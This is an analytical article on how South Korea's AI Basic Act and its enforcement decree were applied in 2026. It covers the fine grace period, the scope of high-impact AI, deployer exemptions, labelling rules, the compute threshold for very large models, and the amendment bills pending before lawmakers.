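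The ministry's September outline said that the grace period would have practically the same effect as suspending the regulation. Min agreed and concluded that the law had lost its enforcement power. BSA disagreed because companies would still have to comply and submit to investigations. Min was more accurate about the advance notice and BSA about the high-impact duties, until the halt to investigations in January 2026 moved the policy much closer to what Min had described.

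As a rough estimate, if officials had a one-in-ten chance each year of catching a missing notice and always imposed the maximum fine, the expected fine would be 3 million won a year, or about US$2,000. The grace period reduces that to zero, removing a deterrent that might have been enough to make a firm add a line to its terms of use. For a missing risk management plan, the expected fine was already close to zero, because a firm that obeys the corrective order pays nothing.

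Min's two points therefore weaken each other. If the fine is too small to deter anyone, deferring it does little harm. Losing investigations is more serious, because firms had more to fear from them than from the fine. Min wrote before the ministry took that step, so his case would be stronger today.

### Duties without penalties

The ministry tells critics that firms must still meet the Act's duties during the grace period, which it says is for guidance (the Korean term, *gyedo gigan*, literally means "guidance period"). That is a fair answer to anyone who says the ministry suspended the Act, but it leaves open whether firms will comply when nobody checks.

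The evidence on whether companies comply without the threat of fines is poor. Nobody appears to have published figures on how many give the notice, label their output or keep a risk management plan. Enquiries to the ministry's support desk show that some firms wanted to comply without that threat, but firms that planned to ignore the Act had no reason to write in. Kang told the November seminar that some companies were considering a separate "medium-risk" category, which would go beyond the Act's requirements, for AI that falls outside the high-impact definition but could still harm consumers. These may well be large firms with legal departments, and their plans are a poor guide to what start-ups are doing.

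A binding duty may also matter in court. If a rejected borrower sued a lender for damages, she could cite a missing risk management plan as evidence that the lender had been careless. If the Assembly had suspended the duties, she would have no breach to cite. It is uncertain how much this would help her, since she would have to learn that AI was involved and show that the missing plan contributed to her loss. Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, told the same seminar that the Act does not deal adequately with damages and redress, and that lawmakers still need to work out how it connects with existing compensation law and insurance. No known judgment appears to rely on a breach of the Act, so the risk of a lawsuit is mostly theoretical for now.

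Min expects real oversight to come from the Personal Information Protection Act, which has its own enforcement agency. 양승엽 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security, notes that Article 37-2 of that law gives people rights of consent and information where AI processes their data. A job applicant could use those rights herself, whereas the AI Basic Act's advance notice goes to the employer that bought the software. The ministry's grace period does not cover the Personal Information Protection Act, so a company that treats 2026 as free of legal risk could be making an expensive mistake.

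The privacy law is a limited substitute, however. It can apply to a hiring tool that misuses personal data, but it does not require AI companies to have risk management plans or to label synthetic videos. Lawmakers have also begun to adapt it to the needs of AI developers. In August 2026, PIPC, the agency that enforces the law, announced in the press release *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026) that an amendment would create a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest.

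## How the enforcement decree limited the duties

The enforcement decree limits the duties themselves, and those limits remain after the grace period ends and fines begin. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, a day before it took effect with the Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026).

When the Ministry of Science and ICT published the draft in November 2025, it described its approach as promoting AI rather than regulating it, with only the minimum necessary requirements. MLex's *South Korea says AI Act enforcement decree to be finalized soon* (2025) lists five issues that drew most of the comments: who counts as an AI business and what each type must do, transparency, safety, the procedure for confirming high-impact AI, and the duties of firms that offer it. These issues cover most of the decree's requirements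 for firms, but the ministry promised only minor amendments. According to Shin & Kim's summary, the text in force keeps most of the draft.

| Subject | Draft of November 2025 | Text in force |
|---|---|---|
| Records on high-impact AI | Kept for five years | Same |
| Safety duties for very large models | 10²⁶ operations, with room for further conditions | 10²⁶ operations, state-of-the-art technology and a likely wide and serious effect on basic rights |
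| Exceptions to notice and labelling | Obvious use of AI, or purely internal use | Same |
| Domestic representative | Three size thresholds, or a request for data after an incident | The same three thresholds, or an earlier fine for disobeying a corrective order |

### Which AI counts as high-impact

In April 2025, a group of civil-society organisations asked the ministry to widen the scope of high-impact AI, add more safeguards and include their nominees among the people drafting the rules, according to MLex's *Enhance safeguards in AI law decrees, South Korea civil society groups demand* (2025). The ministry could have added areas to the Act's list by decree, but it added none. Min, a privacy lawyer, wrote that this effectively froze the scope of regulation at the minimum the Act required.

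The area for judgments about people's rights and obligations is open-ended, with hiring and loans only as examples, so "froze" is a little strong. Lee thinks that staff appraisals, promotions and insurance underwriting could also fall within it. But 김 reports that Kang Ji-won, the lawyer who spoke at the November 2026 seminar, asked whether it includes insurance pricing, automated investing and personnel decisions other than hiring. The ministry could therefore widen or narrow the list in practice without amending the decree.

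An AI system in a listed area is high-impact only if its potential effects are also serious enough. The main factors in the draft decree were the effect on basic rights, the severity and frequency of that effect, and the particular features of the sector. According to Lee, the ministry's guidelines add the consequences of a malfunction and how much a human actually intervenes.

Human involvement may determine whether the high-impact rules apply to many uses of AI in hiring and lending, but the ministry's outline of the draft decree does not mention it. It appears in the guidelines, which Eichen describes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* as interpretive rather than legally binding. A company that falls outside the high-impact rules because a recruiter makes the final decision is therefore relying on the ministry's current interpretation.

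The November draft gave the ministry 30 days to answer a firm's request for confirmation, which it could extend once by 30 days if it gave written reasons. CCIA had complained of waits of 60 to 90 days under the September draft, so industry may have won a concession. The firm applies online with an outline of its product and training data, and the ministry expects it to have done its own review first. Lee still advises companies to plan for a long wait when scheduling launches. The ministry's support desk offers free advice in the meantime, but does not rule on whether a system is high-impact.

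It is doubtful whether the government has enough people for this work. In October 2026 a lawmaker, Kim Sun-min, obtained staffing figures for the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a public body that handles high-impact AI. According to *고영향 AI 담당 8명 전원 겸직⋯NIA "증원 검토* (최, 2026), all eight staff assigned to the subject also had other jobs, and the agency's plan put the high-impact work at about 30%. If that means 30% of each person's time, the work amounts to two to three full-time posts. The agency's head said he would consider adding staff.

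### Letting one firm's work count for another

The draft decree gave firms two ways to satisfy the high-impact duties without taking new measures. One was to rely on the same or similar measures they had already taken under another law, such as the Digital Medical Products Act. The ministry added this rule after hearing from other authorities, including those for medicines, finance and nuclear safety. Since a maker of diagnostic software gains nothing from writing two risk management plans, the rule is sensible as long as officials check that the measures really are similar.

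The other rule, for deployers, was more controversial. Under the text BSA quotes in its December 2025 filing, a deployer counts as having taken the Article 34 measures if the developer has taken "all or some" of the first three and the deployer has not significantly changed how the system functions. Those three are the plans for managing risk, explaining results and protecting users.

Suppose a recruitment site offers employers a CV-ranking AI developed by another firm, and that firm has written only a risk management plan. Under a literal reading of the rule, the site would also count as having arranged human oversight and kept records.

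Min objected that the rule would exempt most companies that use AI but do not build it. BSA, a business lobby, also wanted the rule deleted. Its members include Microsoft and OpenAI, which could end up doing work that the rule takes off their customers. BSA still has a good argument that a developer cannot provide the human oversight, because only the deployer knows how people use the AI day to day.

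The ministry's draft guidelines narrowed the exemption. A firm that builds a general-purpose model into its own system would count as having significantly changed the model, and so as the developer of a high-impact system. A start-up that makes a CV-ranking tool from a large language model could not just say that the model's maker was responsible. BSA replied that most deployers adjust the systems they buy, and that it was unclear how much fine-tuning (further training on a firm's own data) would turn a deployer into a developer.

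Deployers may also struggle to use the exemption. Lee warns that a company can rely on a developer's measures only if it can prove that the developer took them. The Federation of Korean Industries complained in October 2026 that developers need only make an effort to supply the necessary information. According to 박, the federation proposed requiring developers to hand over their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection.

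In exchange, the federation wants the decree to stop requiring operators to publish information about these measures. Operators must currently post the main points of the three plans and the supervisor's name and contact details on their website or at their premises, leaving out trade secrets. The federation argues that most of the material is too sensitive to publish. But a rejected job applicant, whom nobody has to notify in advance, may have no other way to find out how the system is managed. The government could require developers to inform deployers and also keep the public posting requirement.

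### The threshold for very large models

The safety duties in Article 32 apply once training uses at least 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The ministry cited American practice, including California's law on frontier AI, which also uses 10²⁶. Min gives the number as operations per second, but it is the total over all of training. He predicts that very few models will ever reach it, but this may prove wrong because the threshold is fixed and developers keep using more computing power.

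BSA objected to the threshold for a different reason, arguing that computing power is a poor measure of risk and soon goes out of date. It asked for a procedure that would let developers show that a model was not dangerous. In December 2025, a draft ministry notice contained the two additional conditions, state-of-the-art technology and a wide and serious effect on people. Shin & Kim's February 2026 summary includes them in the definition, so an AI system must meet both as well as the computing threshold.

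This gives developers more room to argue that the duties don't apply to them. The condition about state-of-the-art technology could also let a system drop out of the safety rules when newer systems overtake it, even though its risks have not changed. Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system that meets all three conditions may also be high-impact, and then has to satisfy both sets of rules.

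### Notices and labels

The decree waives both notices and labels where the use of AI is obvious, and it also exempts AI that a firm uses only for its own internal business. The internal-use exemption makes Kang's example of a lender more worrying. Even if a lender with its own screening AI counts as an AI business operator, it might claim that the screening is internal. That claim would be weak, because the result goes to a customer, but the ministry should rule it out.

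The federation also wants clearer rules on in-house AI, and it wants the internal-use treatment to cover AI that affiliated companies share under proper security controls. It asks for separate treatment only for in-house AI that is not high-impact, so its request is compatible with Kang's concern about loan screening.

The ministry made the draft's labelling rules stricter. The September 2025 version would have let firms choose between a label that people can recognise and one that only software can read. The November version added that a firm using a machine-readable label must also tell users at least once, in text or sound, that AI made the output. BSA asked the ministry to restore the September wording, arguing that repeated notices would tire users and that the change undermined international standards for recording where content came from.

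The ministry kept the additional notice in its guidelines. 조 reports complaints that the notice leaves firms little reason to use invisible watermarks. However, a notice informs the first user, while a watermark can stay with the file when that user passes it on. Realistic fakes must carry a clearly recognisable label, so an invisible mark is not enough for them.

The guidelines also let a chatbot or game use a logo or pop-up to mark content that stays inside the service, but content that users can download or share needs clearer marking, according to the International Trade Administration.

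BSA also wanted an exemption for minor edits, such as removing noise or blurring a number plate, and cited a similar exception in the EU's AI Act. A bill that Kim Woo-young of the Democratic Party filed in July 2026 would exempt simple editing. However, 안 reports that the bill's examples include generating a background as well as correcting colours. A generated background can make someone appear to be in a place they have never been, so that exemption would need careful limits.

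### When a foreign firm needs a representative

A foreign operator with no Korean office must appoint a representative if it meets any one of three thresholds:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year

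Min argued that these thresholds spare all but the largest technology companies, but the second threshold also covers many smaller firms because it is set at only US$6.6 million in AI revenue. BSA had the opposite complaint, that the revenue tests should count only money earned from users in South Korea. A large software group with few Korean customers can meet the first threshold on its worldwide revenue, while an app with 900,000 daily Korean users and little revenue meets none of the three. Counting only Korean revenue would exclude the software group but still not cover the app.

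The November draft had a fourth trigger that could apply to smaller firms: a request from officials for data after an incident involving the firm's AI service. The final decree replaced this trigger with a previous fine for disobeying a corrective order. Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration both describe the final version.

The new trigger has almost no effect during the grace period, because the ministry is withholding the fines that would activate it. A fine in an exceptional case of grave harm might still activate it, if the ministry is willing to impose one. The draft trigger required only a request for data, so it could have taken effect during the grace period, at least after a serious incident.

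Even when fines resume, the trigger for requiring a small foreign firm to appoint a representative will come late. A representative gives officials someone in the country to deal with, but they would first have to investigate the firm, issue an order, establish that the firm had disobeyed it and impose a fine, all without a representative. It is unclear who asked for the change. In its filing, BSA proposes amendments to the revenue tests and the representative's liability, but none to this trigger.

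### Complaints that officials may set aside

The exception that lets officials ignore complaints made for an improper purpose could cover honest complaints as well as malicious ones from competitors. BSA quotes the draft decree's two examples of such a purpose, obstructing officials and pursuing the complainant's private interest. A rejected applicant who wants her case reconsidered also has a private interest, so officials could ignore her complaint.

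BSA asked for a way to appeal such decisions. It disagreed with the civil-society groups about how readily officials should investigate, but both had reason to dislike a rule that left so much to the ministry's judgement. The rule will matter more once the ministry stops holding back most investigations.

### The people AI makes decisions about

In the interview *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The Rights of 'Affected Persons'"), Jang Yeo-kyung of the Institute for Digital Rights argues that the Act's biggest flaw is that it frees hospitals and companies that use AI from responsibility. She wants patients and job applicants to have rights of their own, including the right to an explanation, to know if their data is used to train AI, and to refuse that use. She also wants affected people and the National Human Rights Commission to be involved in impact assessments.

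The decree could not have met most of these demands, because the Act itself defines users and specifies whom operators must notify. But the ministry had the power to add high-impact areas and to require more in the plans firms must write.

Under the November draft of the decree, an impact assessment must identify the groups affected, such as students, patients or job seekers, and the rights at stake. It must also cover how to prevent harm and make up for losses. But the assessment is voluntary, so a private recruiter can avoid these requirements by not doing one.

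In May 2026 the ministry proposed an amendment to the decree. Shin & Kim explain that it would include job seekers among the groups with poor access to AI, who can receive help with the cost of AI services. The amendment was due to take effect on 21 July. It would not entitle job applicants to know that an employer had used AI to reject them.

### How the rules worked in 2026

Enquiries to the support desk support industry's complaint that the rules are vague. Of the 461 enquiries, 46% concerned transparency and 25% concerned whether a system was high-impact. The large share for transparency probably reflects the number of firms offering generative AI, as well as real confusion about labels. The total doesn't show how many firms asked, since one firm may have asked several times.

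Some of the detailed rules were also unfinished. The ministry published a draft notice on the duties for high-impact AI in March and another on safety for very large models in July. Neither was final by 29 October, when the federation announced its 19 requests and urged the ministry to finish both notices. BSA had warned the previous December that firms would have to comply with unsettled rules, and this was still partly true nine months after the Act took effect.

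The Act defines generative AI as AI that produces output by imitating the structure and characteristics of its input data. The federation fears that this includes AI that predicts scores or probabilities. If so, a CV-scoring program would require advance notice even if it were not high-impact. The federation has therefore also asked to limit the term to AI meant for making text, pictures, video and similar content.

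The federation also asked which of the drug industry's research tools are exempt. The guidelines exempt AI used as a research and development tool from the high-impact duties, but firms cannot tell whether the exemption covers software that searches for drug candidates or predicts toxicity.

The ministry's planned revision of the high-impact guidelines may answer some of these questions. 서울신문 reports that the revision covers the criteria for high-impact AI and the duties of operators, and is meant to reduce confusion in fields such as health care and transport. The new guidelines would presumably be no more binding than the old ones, so they would not meet Hanyang University law professor Seon Ji-won's demand for criteria in binding legislation.

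The civil-society complaint that the rules protect too little is harder to test, because the ministry has investigated too little to show whether harmful systems fall outside the high-impact rules. But the complaint about affected persons does not depend on such evidence, because the gap is in the text of the Act.

Lawmakers are proposing both stricter and looser rules. Among the nine amendment bills of summer 2026, one from Jeon Jong-deok of the Progressive Party covers AI used for job placement, personnel management and assigning work to employees. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party would make firms set limits in advance on what AI agents may do, and a bill from Kim Seong-won of the People Power Party would let the state designate and manage models that endanger national security. Kim Woo-young's bill would relax the labelling rules. Ahn Cheol-soo, also of the People Power Party, would divide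 the labelling duty so that developers add machine-readable marks and deployers add labels that people can recognise.

Ahn's proposal would address a complaint by CCIA (2025) and the federation that the law does not separate the duties of developers and deployers clearly enough. A committee was still considering a bill of this kind in late September. Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service wants clearer rules on liability, but at the November seminar he urged lawmakers to assess the social and economic effects of new regulation before they pass it.
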